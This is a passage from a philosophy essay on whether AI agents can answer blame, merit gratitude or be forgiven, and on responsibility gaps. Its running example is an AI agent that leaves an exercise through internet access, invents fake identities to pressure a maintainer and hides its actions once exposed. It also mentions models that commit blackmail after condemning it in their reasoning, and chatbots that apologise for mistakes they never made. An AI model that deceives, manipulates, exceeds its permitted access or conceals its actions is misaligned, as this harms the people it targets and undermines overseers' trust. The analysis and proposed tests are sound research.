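Staying detached might also do harm. Stedtler and Leventi cite evidence that how people interact with robots can influence how they later interact with other people. Someone who spends her working day overruling polite, articulate AI agents may start to treat her colleagues' objections as something to manage rather than consider. That would be a good reason for people to be courteous to machines, or for developers to make them sound less human, but it would not make resentment toward machines more fitting.

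## Whether a language model can answer blame

A chatbot nearly always replies to a complaint, often with an apology. Several philosophers hold that only something that can answer blame is a proper target of it, so it matters whether such a reply really answers the complaint.

### Blame as something addressed to someone

Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of a 1987 essay, points out that a child can be spiteful, a person with psychosis hostile and a sociopath indifferent, although Strawson exempts all of them. If resentment is a response to ill will, it should be fitting toward them too, so something besides quality of will must explain the exemptions. On his reading of Strawson, blaming people means demanding something of them, not just recording their faults. Watson suggests that such a demand is intelligible only within certain limits, and that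 exempt people fall outside them.

Even if Altehenger and her co-authors are right that Tesber, the self-driving taxi, is indifferent to the man in the lane, it may still be exempt from blame, as the spiteful child is despite being spiteful.

Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* sets out an argument that Watson, Stephen Darwall and Shoemaker share. It holds that responsible agents are those who can fill the role of the person blamed. Resentment and indignation are addressed to that person, who must therefore be able to take in what they convey. Taking it in means feeling guilt and expressing it through apology and amends, which requires some grasp of why the act was wrong. An address also seeks a response from the particular person addressed. If a mother tells her children to clean their rooms and their grandmother overhears and does it for them, the demand has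 not achieved its aim, even though the rooms are clean.

T. M. Scanlon objects that people often keep their resentment to themselves, and that a private feeling communicates nothing. Macnamara replies that "communication" covers messages as well as the act of sending them. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is in the owner's garage. Likewise, if the maintainer fumes about the fake identities but never writes to anyone, his resentment is still a message meant for whoever deceived him.

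Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what the target of blame must understand. Darwall requires the target to recognise the blamer's authority to make the demand. Shoemaker thinks blame also invites the wrongdoer to feel what the injured person feels, so he requires a kind of empathy.

McKenna, in *A Speaker-Meaning Theory of Moral Responsibility*, compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. Yogi Bear takes Booboo's picnic basket (the moral infraction), Booboo asks how he could do such a thing (moral address), and Yogi explains that he searched for berries all day and found none (moral account). In another version, Yogi says truthfully that he thought the basket was his own. To offer this excuse, he has to see that what he did looks like theft. McKenna concludes that someone can have a morally criticisable motive only if they have mastered the conventions by which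 a community reads motives from actions. In his later book, *Conversation and Responsibility*, McKenna argues that the wrongdoer's action itself carries a meaning. Resentment is a response to that meaning, and the wrongdoer can continue the exchange with an apology, a justification or an excuse.

A language model can satisfy McKenna's requirement more easily than Darwall's. Its training text contains many examples of people inferring motives from one another's actions. The agent that pressed the maintainer edited its activity to look harmless, which required some understanding of what looks harmful. But a system could know how its actions will look and still give the maintainer's objection no weight. Darwall would ask whether the agent could treat the objection as a reason specifically because the maintainer was entitled to make it.

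Making blame depend on understanding could turn extreme evil into its own excuse. *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) reports Watson's argument that Strawson's theory has this consequence if it includes moral address, presumably because someone wicked enough may be beyond the reach of any moral demand. A developer could then exempt an AI system from blame by making it more indifferent. One way to avoid this is to exempt only targets that cannot understand a complaint, and not those that understand it but do not care.

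Dividing answering into four steps helps show which of these the agent resembles. Someone who fully answers a complaint recognises it, gives their actual reason for the act, accepts that the act was wrong, and acts differently because of that.

### Recognising the complaint

Suppose the maintainer had told the agent, while it was still running, that it had no right to invent people to wear him down. The agent would almost certainly have replied relevantly, because the accounts had already answered the student's objections with justifications and denials. But a system can reply relevantly to the words of a complaint without registering whether the complaint is true.

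Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), describe an October 2024 exchange with Microsoft Copilot that the user opened by saying a wrong answer from Copilot a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be, and only then asked what the topic had been. Nothing in the conversation showed that it had given such an answer. A shop assistant who heard a similar story would probably ask for the receipt before accepting fault. Magnus and colleagues say that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not it has any basis.

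Their examples come from products released in 2023 and 2024, and later systems may be harder to push into an apology. Researchers could test this by giving a model pairs of equally angry complaints, with only one complaint in each pair supported by the record of what the model did. A model that conceded the justified complaint and disputed the other would be responding to what it had done. That would still not meet Darwall's standard, since accounting software can also check a claim against a record.

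Researchers could test whether an agent recognizes authority by keeping the requested action the same and changing who asks for it. A maintainer might say "Stop, this is my project", and an operator might say "Stop, the exercise is over". Both are asking the agent to stop, but only the first request relies on the maintainer's right to decide what happens to his project. An agent that obeyed its operator but only changed tactics with the maintainer would be treating his objection as an obstacle. The real agent changed tactics after the public challenge, which suggests it may have treated the objection this way, unless it thought the people objecting were characters in an exercise.

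### Giving the reason that moved the act

A model may recognise a complaint and still be unable to explain what it did. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot running on a Llama model for links to its sources. The chatbot said it could not provide any and, when asked why, replied that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, the chatbot said that its training data did not include web addresses, that it had instructions not to give direct links, and that it should not have made the claims about copyright.

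Nothing in the exchange shows that the last explanation was any closer to the truth, though it sounds the most honest, partly because it withdraws the one before it. The model also produced it under more pressure. In another exchange, when a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, it replied, "It was a subconscious bias on my part." People say this too, but they usually infer it from their own behaviour, since nobody can directly observe a subconscious bias.

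People also get their own reasons wrong. A manager may sincerely say that he rejected an applicant for lack of experience when the real reason was her accent. But he can often remember some of what he was considering, in addition to looking at what he did. The maintainer's agent could have explained the fake identities by reading the log of its own actions, but AISI could have read the same log. Such an explanation might be correct, but it would not give the agent any special authority about its reasons.

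Reasoning that a model writes before it acts seems more useful for answering blame than an explanation written after someone complains, but it does not always control what the model does. Some models condemned blackmail in their reasoning and then committed it. Anthropic's researchers learned more about what caused this behavior by changing the models' situation than by reading their reasoning.

The same method can test a single explanation. An experimenter asks a model each question twice, once with a note that suggests a particular answer. When the note changes the answer but the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, the stated reason is at best incomplete. Even when the reasoning does mention the note, the model may have inferred its influence from reading the prompt, as an outside observer could, without detecting that influence.

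To rule out such guesses, researchers can change something that doesn't appear in the text. They might strengthen the internal activity that usually accompanies a concept, such as the sea, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. If the model names the concept before writing anything that could reveal the change, it has some access to its own states. The researchers would also need runs with no change, to see how often the model falsely claims to notice something. Even a high success rate would not show that a model can report why it acted. Detecting one planted concept is much simpler than explaining why the agent chose deception when it could have given up, which is what the maintainer wants to know.

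### Accepting that the act was wrong

Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Its twelve features include admitting the facts, accepting responsibility, naming the broken principle, committing to reform and redress, and having the right intentions and feelings, such as sorrow and sympathy for the victim. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold has hardly any of these features. Magnus and colleagues think even an elaborate chatbot apology is no better than the bank's, because the words of sympathy do not come from any feeling.

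They do not rely on the list alone, since ordinary human apologies also fall short of it. They make the stronger claim that chatbots cannot apologise at all. Apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, so a system might be able to state facts but not to apologise. Apologising also requires first-person attitudes. When we hear someone say "I am angry", we form a belief about the speaker, not about ourselves. A model that echoes other people's first-person sentences may likewise use "I" fluently without having any beliefs about itself.

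This argument gives us good reason not to treat a chatbot's "I am sorry" as proof of regret, but it does not show that AI agents have no states about themselves. The agent that pressed the maintainer had to distinguish the accounts it controlled and its own earlier actions from those of others. To do so, it needed some way to mark certain facts as being about itself, though perhaps only in the thin sense in which a chess program distinguishes its pieces from its opponent's.

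Magnus and colleagues also argue that chatbots lack the moral agency that apologies require. An apology repairs a relationship, and anyone who accepts one assumes that the apologizer is accountable and can make credible commitments. They think chatbots don't qualify because chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and couldn't make plans or maintain long-term relationships even if they did. The claim about beliefs is controversial, and they acknowledge that Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. The claim about planning fits a chatbot answering one question at a time better than it fits an agent that pursues a task over many steps.

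Users might instead treat chatbot apologies as a fiction, but Magnus and colleagues think we would usually learn only about an imaginary chatbot by doing so. Other fictions are more useful. Imagining a hunter called Orion in the sky, for example, helps us find real stars. Magnus and colleagues accept that pretending a chatbot makes assertions might be useful in the same way, because we can learn about the world from reliable output. They allow that pretending it apologises could also become useful if a system apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Such apologies would alert users to mistakes, as a warning light alerts a driver to a fault, but they would not mean that anyone was sorry.

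Developers may have little incentive to build such a system. Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred chatbot apologies that included explanatory detail and expressed empathy. A company that trains its models to please users may get moving apologies whether or not they match the seriousness of the mistake.

An apology can also affect its hearer without reporting a real feeling. Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, note that human emotional expressions make appeals as well as communicating states. Crying is an appeal for help, and angry shouting is a demand to back off. A display of remorse is presumably an appeal to the injured person to be less harsh. Softening toward a person who shows remorse can spare them some distress. If the agent feels nothing, softening spares it no distress, and the maintainer may stop asking who will put things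 right.

### Whether a machine could feel guilt

On Macnamara's account, a model would not answer blame merely by admitting everything, because taking blame in requires the capacity to feel guilt. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot have feelings. He argues that machines with artificial general intelligence could have emotions, though he does not claim to settle the matter. If an emotion need not involve feeling, guilt might be a state defined by what it does, such as keeping attention on a wrong and prompting repair. The "machine guilt" that Cogley proposes for robots is a state of this kind.

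Researchers have also given a form of "guilt" to populations of very simple software agents. In 2025, they reported that it could be a stable strategy that benefited the agents and increased cooperation, according to Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* This suggests that agents far simpler than a language model can have something that serves part of guilt's social function. The result gives no reason to think that language models have it, or that the simple agents understood what a wrong is.

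Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, denies that ChatGPT 4o has any emotions, values or interests. She argues that it prefers no state of affairs for itself, so it can write the words "love" and "care" without aiming at or avoiding either. Functionalists about desire would want to test whether the system has no preferences. Currie also mentions ChatGPT's statement that it cannot act out of love or compassion, but this statement deserves no more weight than its apologies, since training can produce either.

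Evidence from inside a model might be better than either kind of statement. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when a model processed stories about guilt, and strengthening the pattern made the model more likely to admit its own mistakes. The pattern would then affect the model's behavior in one of the ways guilt affects a person's. But it might only represent the concept of guilt, which a novelist can use to write a guilty character without feeling guilty. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern appeared when the model itself had harmed someone but not when it read about somebody else doing the same thing. Even then, researchers would not know whether the model felt anything.

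Macnamara mentions, but does not pursue, the objection that reactive attitudes might seek a response that requires no moral competence. The maintainer might, for example, be satisfied with an accurate admission and a reliable change in behaviour, as people often are with a large company. But Darwall thinks resentment seeks the other party's acknowledgement that they wronged someone. If the maintainer wants only a reliable change, he has probably stopped resenting the agent and begun to manage it.

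### Acting differently because of the complaint

A correction can affect the rest of a conversation because the model receives the earlier exchange as part of its input, but the effect may end when the conversation does. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots keep nothing from earlier chats, and that users of chatbots with a memory feature may lack access to it or have turned it off for privacy. A chatbot's promise to do better may therefore have no effect on later conversations.

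One way to preserve a correction is to save a note that the system reads in later sessions. A man who forgets everything overnight might keep a diary. If he reads each morning that he lied to his neighbour, and sees why he should not do it again, he acts for that reason even though he needs the diary to remind him. If his carer has written only "do not speak to the neighbour" and he obeys without knowing why, the neighbour is safer, but he has not answered her complaint. A model's saved note could work either way.

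Developers can also use a complaint to retrain a model. If Anthropic did this, it might be acting like the grandmother who cleans the children's rooms, because the maintainer directed his complaint at the agent and someone else would have complied with it. Magnus and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot's better performance after an apology does not show that the apology expressed a change of heart. But training might instead resemble parenting, since parents shape children's habits and the children may come to understand the reasons behind them. A retrained model would be closer to answering the complaint if it could apply the maintainer's reasons to new cases.

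An experiment could look for this difference. Some agents would receive the maintainer's complaint with his reasons, others only an instruction not to create extra accounts, and others nothing. Later, each agent would have a chance to deceive someone in a way the instruction did not cover, such as inventing an expert's endorsement. If the agents given the reasons deceived people less often than those given only the instruction, the reasons would have had an effect that the instruction alone did not. The researchers would also have to include situations where nobody seemed to be watching, because the maintainer's agent reacted to exposure by hiding what it had done.

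### Which thing the complaint addresses

When someone complains to a person about a wrong, the person who hears the complaint is usually the one who did the wrong and can make amends. With a language model, these roles may belong to different things. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A company can run many instances from the same weights at once, each with its own record of a conversation or task. In each instance, the model presents a character, usually a helpful assistant.

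The weights last longer than any single instance and carry the model's dispositions. To learn whether Mythos 5 is generally unscrupulous, the maintainer should care about the weights, and researchers could run the same situation many times to see how often the model deceives. But the weights do nothing until someone runs them. While one instance was deceiving the maintainer, other instances may have been helping people with their homework, and anyone who resented the weights would resent them all. The weights also could not make amends by themselves, since Anthropic would have to change them.

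The running instance is a better target for resentment because it carried out the deception. Before AISI stopped the runs, the instance could have made amends by withdrawing the code and admitting that it controlled the accounts. Afterward, the maintainer could still resent it, as people resent the dead, but it could no longer reply.

Engineers might start another instance from the same weights. If they gave it the first instance's full record and let it continue from where the first stopped, there would be some reason to call it the same agent. If they merely told it about the incident, it would be more like someone learning of a relative's crime. Its apology would then come from a third party and so lack one of the features on Smith's list. If engineers restored the record in two instances, both would have the same past, and it is unclear whether an apology from one would count for the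 other.

Users talk to the character, so it may seem like the natural target of blame. It can remain recognisable across many conversations and even when a new model replaces the old one, so it might appear able to make a promise and keep it. But its apology may be only part of the role. Magnus and colleagues imagine a character in a computer game apologising for forgetting the player's real birthday. We would still be pretending that the character had an attitude toward the player. If "the character" instead means how the system reliably behaves, it refers to dispositions that depend on the weights and the system's instructions, so resenting it would raise the same problems as resenting the weights.

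The maintainer and the student encountered invented identities, not the usual assistant character. If a man sends insulting letters under three names, a recipient who finds out stops resenting three people and resents him instead. For the same reason, the maintainer should direct any resentment at the instance behind the accounts, not at the people it invented.

A system that kept detailed records for years and used them in every session would bring these roles closer together, because the same system could do the wrong, receive the complaint and later act on it. The maintainer would not get this from an ordinary new conversation with Mythos 5. He would be writing to a new instance with no record of what happened to him, and even if it apologised at once, it would not be the instance that had deceived him.

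## Gratitude, praise and forgiveness toward AI systems

People sometimes thank AI systems as well as complain to them. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies 250,000 conversations by the user's tone. Users gave terse commands in 81.5 percent of the conversations, were polite in 5.6 percent (for example, by saying "please" or "thank you"), and were rude in 0.9 percent.

An agent might merit gratitude even if it lacks the capacities needed to merit resentment. To resent someone is to make a demand that they must be able to understand, while people are often grateful for good will that nobody demanded. So although the objective stance excludes both attitudes on Strawson's account, it may not follow that if nobody can fittingly resent an AI system, nobody can fittingly thank one.

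### Being grateful to someone

A bride can be grateful that it did not rain on her wedding day, and grateful to a friend for driving her to the church. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, being grateful *that* something happened relates a person only to a fact, while being grateful *to* someone relates her to a benefactor and what the benefactor did. Many philosophers now regard the first as just gladness. A traveller rescued by a stranger is glad to be alive, but if she is grateful to the stranger, she also wishes him well and is ready to help him if he needs it.

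In *Propositional Gratitude* (2012), Sean McAleer argues that being grateful that something happened is more basic than being grateful to someone, and that it matters morally because of its connection with humility. Rush replies in *Motivating propositional gratitude* that existing accounts give no good reason to include it in a theory of gratitude. Tony Manela argues that each kind can occur without the other. For example, a man may be grateful to his aunt for arranging a job interview that he wishes she had not arranged. This dispute makes little difference to the question of gratitude toward AI systems, because a person can be glad of what a thing did whatever the thing is like.

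Most philosophers say that gratitude to a benefactor requires the benefactor to be an agent who acted intentionally, and Manela says that the benefactor must have intended to benefit the recipient. Some add that the benefactor must have given something up or done more than duty required, or that the recipient must have wanted the help. These added conditions may affect only how much gratitude is appropriate, not whether any is.

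McAleer doubts that the benefactor must be an agent. He describes a prospector who finds gold on a mountain and says he is grateful to the mountain. Manela suggests that it would be just as accurate to say the prospector is glad he found gold there. Karen Bardsley also drops the agency requirement. She thinks gratitude can be appropriate toward anything that gives someone an undeserved benefit, as long as the benefit did not come from an accidental or regrettable feature of that thing. Her conditions would easily justify gratitude to a chatbot, whose helpfulness is not accidental. But they would also make it appropriate for a burglar who fell asleep on the sofa to be grateful to the smoke alarm that woke him.

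### A warning about two drugs

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Later in the conversation, she asks how often to apply the miconazole gel that her dentist prescribed for a mouth infection. The chatbot warns her that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding and tells her to speak to her pharmacist before using the gel. She does so and comes to no harm.

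If AI systems are exempt, the warning meets only the conditions that concern the woman, since it helped her and she wanted the help. The chatbot had no regard for her and did not intend to benefit her, so she would make the prospector's mistake by being grateful to it. Pharmacy software that checks prescriptions against a list could have given the same warning, and few people would feel they owed the software anything.

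She can still be grateful to people. Doctors reported the interaction, other people wrote the warnings the model learned from, and developers trained it to mention dangers that users have not asked about. None of them had her in mind, but many meant to protect patients like her. The developers probably also wanted to make money, but most philosophers allow a benefactor to have mixed motives. So her gratitude has fitting human targets even if the chatbot is not one. In the case of the agent with the fake identities, by contrast, no human had the attitude that the maintainer resented.

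On the desire-based view of good will, the chatbot may also qualify, depending on why it gave the warning. If it desired her safety as an end in itself, it acted from partial good will and intended to benefit her. If it desired only a high rating, it was more like a waiter who is kind to customers for the tips. Researchers could test this by giving a chatbot a reason not to warn her. They might tell it that its operator wants to sell the gel, or that this user gives low ratings to answers with medical warnings. If it still warned her, however they worded the situation, the desire for a high rating would be a less likely explanation.

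The chatbot gave up nothing by warning her, but this need not rule out gratitude. A friend who mentions the danger in passing also gives up almost nothing and still merits thanks. Some philosophers answer a similar worry about an omnipotent god by saying that even he must choose whom to benefit, and so gives up the chance to benefit someone else. But a company can run many instances of a model at once, so the one that answered her was not choosing her over anyone.

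The condition about duty is harder to apply, because giving such warnings is arguably part of the chatbot's job. The philosopher Daniel Lyons suggests that a swimmer may not owe a lifeguard gratitude for the rescue itself but may owe it because the lifeguard freely took on the duty, whereas a model never chose its job. Seneca allowed gratitude for a dutiful act when a motive beyond duty was decisive, so on his view the answer again depends on whether the chatbot had such a motive.

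Even if the chatbot meets these conditions, it is unclear what the woman could do in return. Gratitude to a person normally includes wishing them well, but she cannot wish a chatbot well if nothing can go well or badly for it. If the chatbot had an intrinsic desire to protect patients, she could at least help satisfy that desire, perhaps by telling other people who take warfarin about the gel.

### Credit for results

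People also praise those who have done nothing for them personally. When someone uses AI to produce good work, it is often unclear whether they deserve praise for it. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described an "achievement gap", in which work produces useful results that no human worker can claim as an achievement. For instance, a radiographer who once spotted tumours herself might now only check that the software is running.

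Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that the gap affects only good results. A person can deserve blame for harm merely by being careless, but usually deserves credit only for effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who publishes text written by a language model may have contributed none of these, and so may deserve little credit if the text is good, but is still to blame if it is false and harms people.

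Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether people judge this way. In 2023, they asked 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore about a scenario in which Robin skims a blog post and publishes it. In some versions, Robin wrote the post. In others, it was written by an ordinary language model or by one further trained on Robin's own writing. The post then either helps many people or spreads harmful disinformation.

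Robin received less credit for using the ordinary model than for writing the post unaided. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference was 18.5 points in the United Kingdom, 24.7 in the United States and 11.8 in China. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. Using the model did not significantly reduce blame in any of the other three countries, and in the United Kingdom it raised blame by 11.4 points. When the model was trained on Robin's earlier writing, Robin received about as much credit as for writing the post unaided, perhaps because participants counted that earlier work.

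These results support the predicted asymmetry, but AI does not explain all of the difference between credit and blame. Participants gave Robin more blame for harm than credit for benefit even when Robin wrote the post. Earp and colleagues also caution that people may not use credit and blame scales in the same way.

Users may judge themselves more generously than they judge the AI. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which students with open access to ChatGPT tended to claim credit for their correct answers and hold the AI responsible for errors.

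The credit that users lose might go to the machine. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, asked 179 Americans about a robot that attacks a man who has entered its owner's garden. Participants praised the robot more than its owner when the man was a criminal, but blamed the owner more than the robot when he was an elderly neighbour with dementia. The robot received about 2.2 points more praise than blame on seven-point scales. Participants judged pets and their owners in much the same way.

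However, people do not always spare machines from blame. In a study of 50 people, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system then hacks into bank accounts. Participants blamed the system more than the user. Washington and Friedman, whose participants blamed employees more than the employer, expect that people may judge very sophisticated robots more like employees.

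Praising a robot also differs from being grateful to it. Across three experiments, *Which Matters More* (2025) found that people based blame mainly on intentions and praise mainly on outcomes. Washington and Friedman's participants may likewise have praised the robot for a good outcome without thinking it meant well.

### Admiring a model's work

A reader can admire a poem without admiring anyone for it. In *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility*, Kubala (2025) applies Strawson's theory to art and argues that admiration for an artist responds to the artist's aesthetic judgement about which possibilities are worth realising. It does not respond to bodily skill, since whether a pianist plays every note of a Chopin étude correctly does not by itself reveal anything about her attitudes. If people learned that a randomised paint machine had made what they took for a Jackson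 Pollock, they would stop crediting Pollock with it, though they might still like the picture.

Kubala holds that people expect an artist to be guided by her judgement, so that she would have done something else if she had thought it would improve the work. She need not be able to explain her choices. A painter may answer "It just seemed right", though this is usually a poor answer from somebody accused of a wrong. Conditions that would exempt someone from resentment may not rule out gratitude to an artist. Kubala thinks readers can be grateful to Christopher Smart for poems he wrote while confined to a hospital for the mentally ill.

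A language model is therefore a better candidate for admiration than for resentment, because admiration doesn't require its target to answer complaints, feel guilt or care about anyone. A model that drafts a poem, rejects a line as sentimental and writes a better one is also more like an artist than like the paint machine. Researchers could test the model's stated judgement by asking it to choose between drafts many times, changing the order of the drafts and the wording of the question. If its preferences stayed the same and also shaped what it wrote, that would be evidence that it was sensitive to quality.

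This might not satisfy Kubala, who requires the artist herself, not just some process below the level of the person, to see the work as having aesthetic value. Someone who thinks a model has no point of view will say that it only reproduces what pleased the people who rated its outputs in training. Human artists also learn from what pleases others, but they can come to disagree with their teachers. A model that defended an unpopular line, and kept it even when it could have won praise for the alternative, would be harder to dismiss.

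The person using the model may also deserve some admiration. Kubala thinks Pollock took responsibility for the qualities of the canvases he chose to show, even though he did not control every curve of paint. Somebody who generates two hundred images and publishes the best one uses similar judgement, whereas Robin, who only skimmed the blog post, used very little. Careful selection can therefore close part of the achievement gap, but it does not restore credit for skill. Kubala admits that people also give artists this kind of credit and that his approach does not explain it.

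### What forgiveness gives up

When a wrongdoer asks for forgiveness and disowns the attitude he showed, forgiving him, in Strawson's sense, means accepting that he has disowned it and giving up the resentment. Accepting an excuse is different. If a woman learns that a man trod on her hand because he was pushed, she has nothing to forgive, since he never wronged her.

The maintainer would be in a similar position if he concluded that the agent was exempt. He would stop resenting it because the resentment was a mistake, and saying "I forgive you" would wrongly imply that it had owed him some regard. He could still do some of what usually goes with forgiveness, such as letting go of the wasted hours or accepting changes from AI agents again once he had good evidence that they no longer deceived people. He could also forgive the AISI staff who gave the agent internet access, if he thought they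 had been careless.

The desire-based view leaves little more to forgive. It may allow the maintainer to call the agent unscrupulous, but forgiving means giving up anger, and a person can forgive a liar while still thinking him a liar. If disapproval was the only fitting response to the agent, the maintainer should disapprove for as long as the agent remains unscrupulous and stop when it changes.

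If the agent did merit resentment, he would have resentment to give up. But the instance that deceived him stopped running without disowning what it did, and a new instance could not do that for it by apologizing. He could still give up his resentment, as people do with the dead, but this would be forgiveness only in a looser sense than Strawson's.

Mistaken forgiveness can also do harm. A man who forgives a chatbot for telling him the wrong dose of a medicine may consider the matter closed, even though a complaint to the developer might protect the next user.

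### Whether mistaken thanks are harmless

Thanking a machine that had no good will is as unfitting as resenting one that had no ill will. Blame seems worse mainly because it usually hurts its target, which is a difference in harm rather than fittingness. The contrast between thanking a machine, which seems harmless, and blaming an innocent person, which seems unjust, also depends on the change of target. If a machine feels nothing, blaming it is no more unjust to it than thanking it. Among people, mistaken thanks can be unjust too. If a ward manager thanks one nurse for catching a dangerous prescription that another nurse caught, the nurse who caught it has good reason to complain.

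Gratitude and resentment may also differ in when they are fitting. A small child who sees her father shivering and brings him a blanket has shown him good will, and he can be grateful to her, though he would not resent her if she had ignored him. Manela allows that people can be appropriately grateful to dolphins, which nobody expects to understand a complaint. The father's feeling is a response to what the child meant to do for him, as gratitude is, though Strawson might call it affection. If this is right, an AI system that wanted to help people but could not understand what it owed them might merit gratitude without ever meriting resentment, while a system that wanted nothing would merit neither.

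Thanking a machine may be worthwhile even if it is unfitting, because it might help people stay polite to each other. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, told participants to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while using it for two writing and advice tasks. They then wrote an email to a fictional employee who had forgotten an important product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. However, Bernays and colleagues report no difference between either group and the neutral one, so it is unclear whether praise made people kinder or blame made them harsher. Participants also wrote the emails straight after a short session, so the results are weak evidence about lasting habits.

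Other evidence suggests that people's manners toward machines are partly separate from their manners toward each other. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which users became less polite to an AI system during an interaction, and did so faster than people talking to each other. If the two are separate, being curt with a chatbot may do little damage to how people treat each other.

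Courtesy toward AI systems has drawbacks. According to *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that users' politeness cost the company tens of millions a year but was "money well spent", though Bernays and colleagues report that he has suggested users leave such words out. A more serious drawback is that thanking a chatbot may deepen a user's attachment to it. *Talking Past the Machine* describes how an AI system creates closeness and trust by mirroring a user's language, even if it has no mental states behind the words. Gratitude could add a sense of debt. Someone who relied on a companion app through a bad winter may feel disloyal about cancelling her subscription, and the company that sells the app could exploit this by having it remind her of that winter. Among people, using a past kindness to make someone feel guilty can cancel the gratitude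 it earned. To find out whether thanking itself deepens attachment, researchers would need to randomly assign some users to thank their chatbot and others not to, since people who are already attached probably thank it more.

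## Responsibility gaps and anger without a fitting target

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm and people can't justifiably hold anyone, human or machine, responsible. Someone who is glad of a chatbot's warning loses very little if there is nobody to thank for it, but a serious injury for which nobody is to blame is harder to accept.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the problem for machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised it for autonomous weapons. Their arguments combine as follows:

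1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine sometimes lack that control.
3. The machine is not responsible for what it does either.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, sometimes nobody is responsible.
5. It is wrong to fight a war with weapons whose killings are typically nobody's responsibility.
6. So it is wrong to fight a war with weapons that really choose their own targets.

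Matthias argues mainly for the claim about lost control, while Sparrow makes the moral claim about war. Both arguments depend on the machine being unfit for blame, because otherwise the machine itself would be responsible.

### Control over a machine that learns

Matthias points out that even a candle has an unwritten manual. If the candle burns normally and its owner sets fire to her house with it, she is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. The owner takes over control of the candle because she knows what to expect of it, and she is responsible only as far as that knowledge extends.

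A learning machine upsets this arrangement because nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lift system learns by trial and error where people will be waiting. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have designed such errors out, since the system learns by making them. Matthias thinks control passes gradually from the programmer to the machine and its surroundings. He also thinks society cannot do without such machines, and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

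His best examples are machines that keep learning while people use them. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so developers can test the model that people will get. But they can't test every situation, and an agent on a long task will encounter some that nobody tested. Developers may fail to predict a particular act but still know what kind of thing could happen. AISI's staff could have foreseen that an agent with open internet access might leave the exercise, even if they could hardly have foreseen the fake identities. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger in his garden isn't excused because he couldn't predict whom it would bite.

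In a note, Matthias similarly allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter. For many victims, though, it may be the main issue. Each published incident also makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the next one.

### Why the machine must be unfit for blame

Matthias says little about blaming the machine, and remarks that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. But the argument for a gap fails if the machine can bear the blame. Parents cannot control their grown-up daughter, but if she robs a shop there is no responsibility gap, because she is responsible for the robbery.

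Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and it has since learned from its own experience, so he compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left home. The commanding officer would be responsible for an artillery shell that fell in the wrong place, but this aircraft chose its own target. The remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. Sparrow holds that a machine can be responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us. If we found out that we had punished the wrong aircraft, we would have to feel that we owed it something. He thinks a machine like that would be a person, and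 armies hoped to avoid sending persons to die in battle by building machines.

This seems to ask too much of a responsible agent. People resent the dead, though nobody can punish them. Tollon's argument that AI systems cannot weigh anyone's interests supports the premise better, but the gap then depends on whether his case for exemption succeeds. If Altehenger and her co-authors are right about Tesber, the indifferent taxi, then Sparrow's aircraft may be ruthless in the same sense. The soldiers' families could truthfully call it ruthless, but they would still have nobody to put on trial. So there may be a gap in accountability but not in attributability. Oimann and Tollon likewise argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about gaps corresponds to older disputes about responsibility, especially over how much the reactive attitudes matter.

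Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to answer for what they do. The comparison supports a responsibility gap less than he thinks, because people severely blame an adult who arms a child, and being unable to predict whom the child would shoot doesn't excuse him. Giving a gun to someone who cannot answer for using it already shows disregard for everyone in range. Sparrow makes a similar point about autonomous weapons when he argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. If that is right, whoever sends the weapon has shown an attitude that the victims' families can fittingly resent.

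However, they would be resenting recklessness, which may fall well short of resenting a massacre. Sparrow's worry about fairness still applies to holding an officer responsible for the whole atrocity.

### Wanting someone to punish

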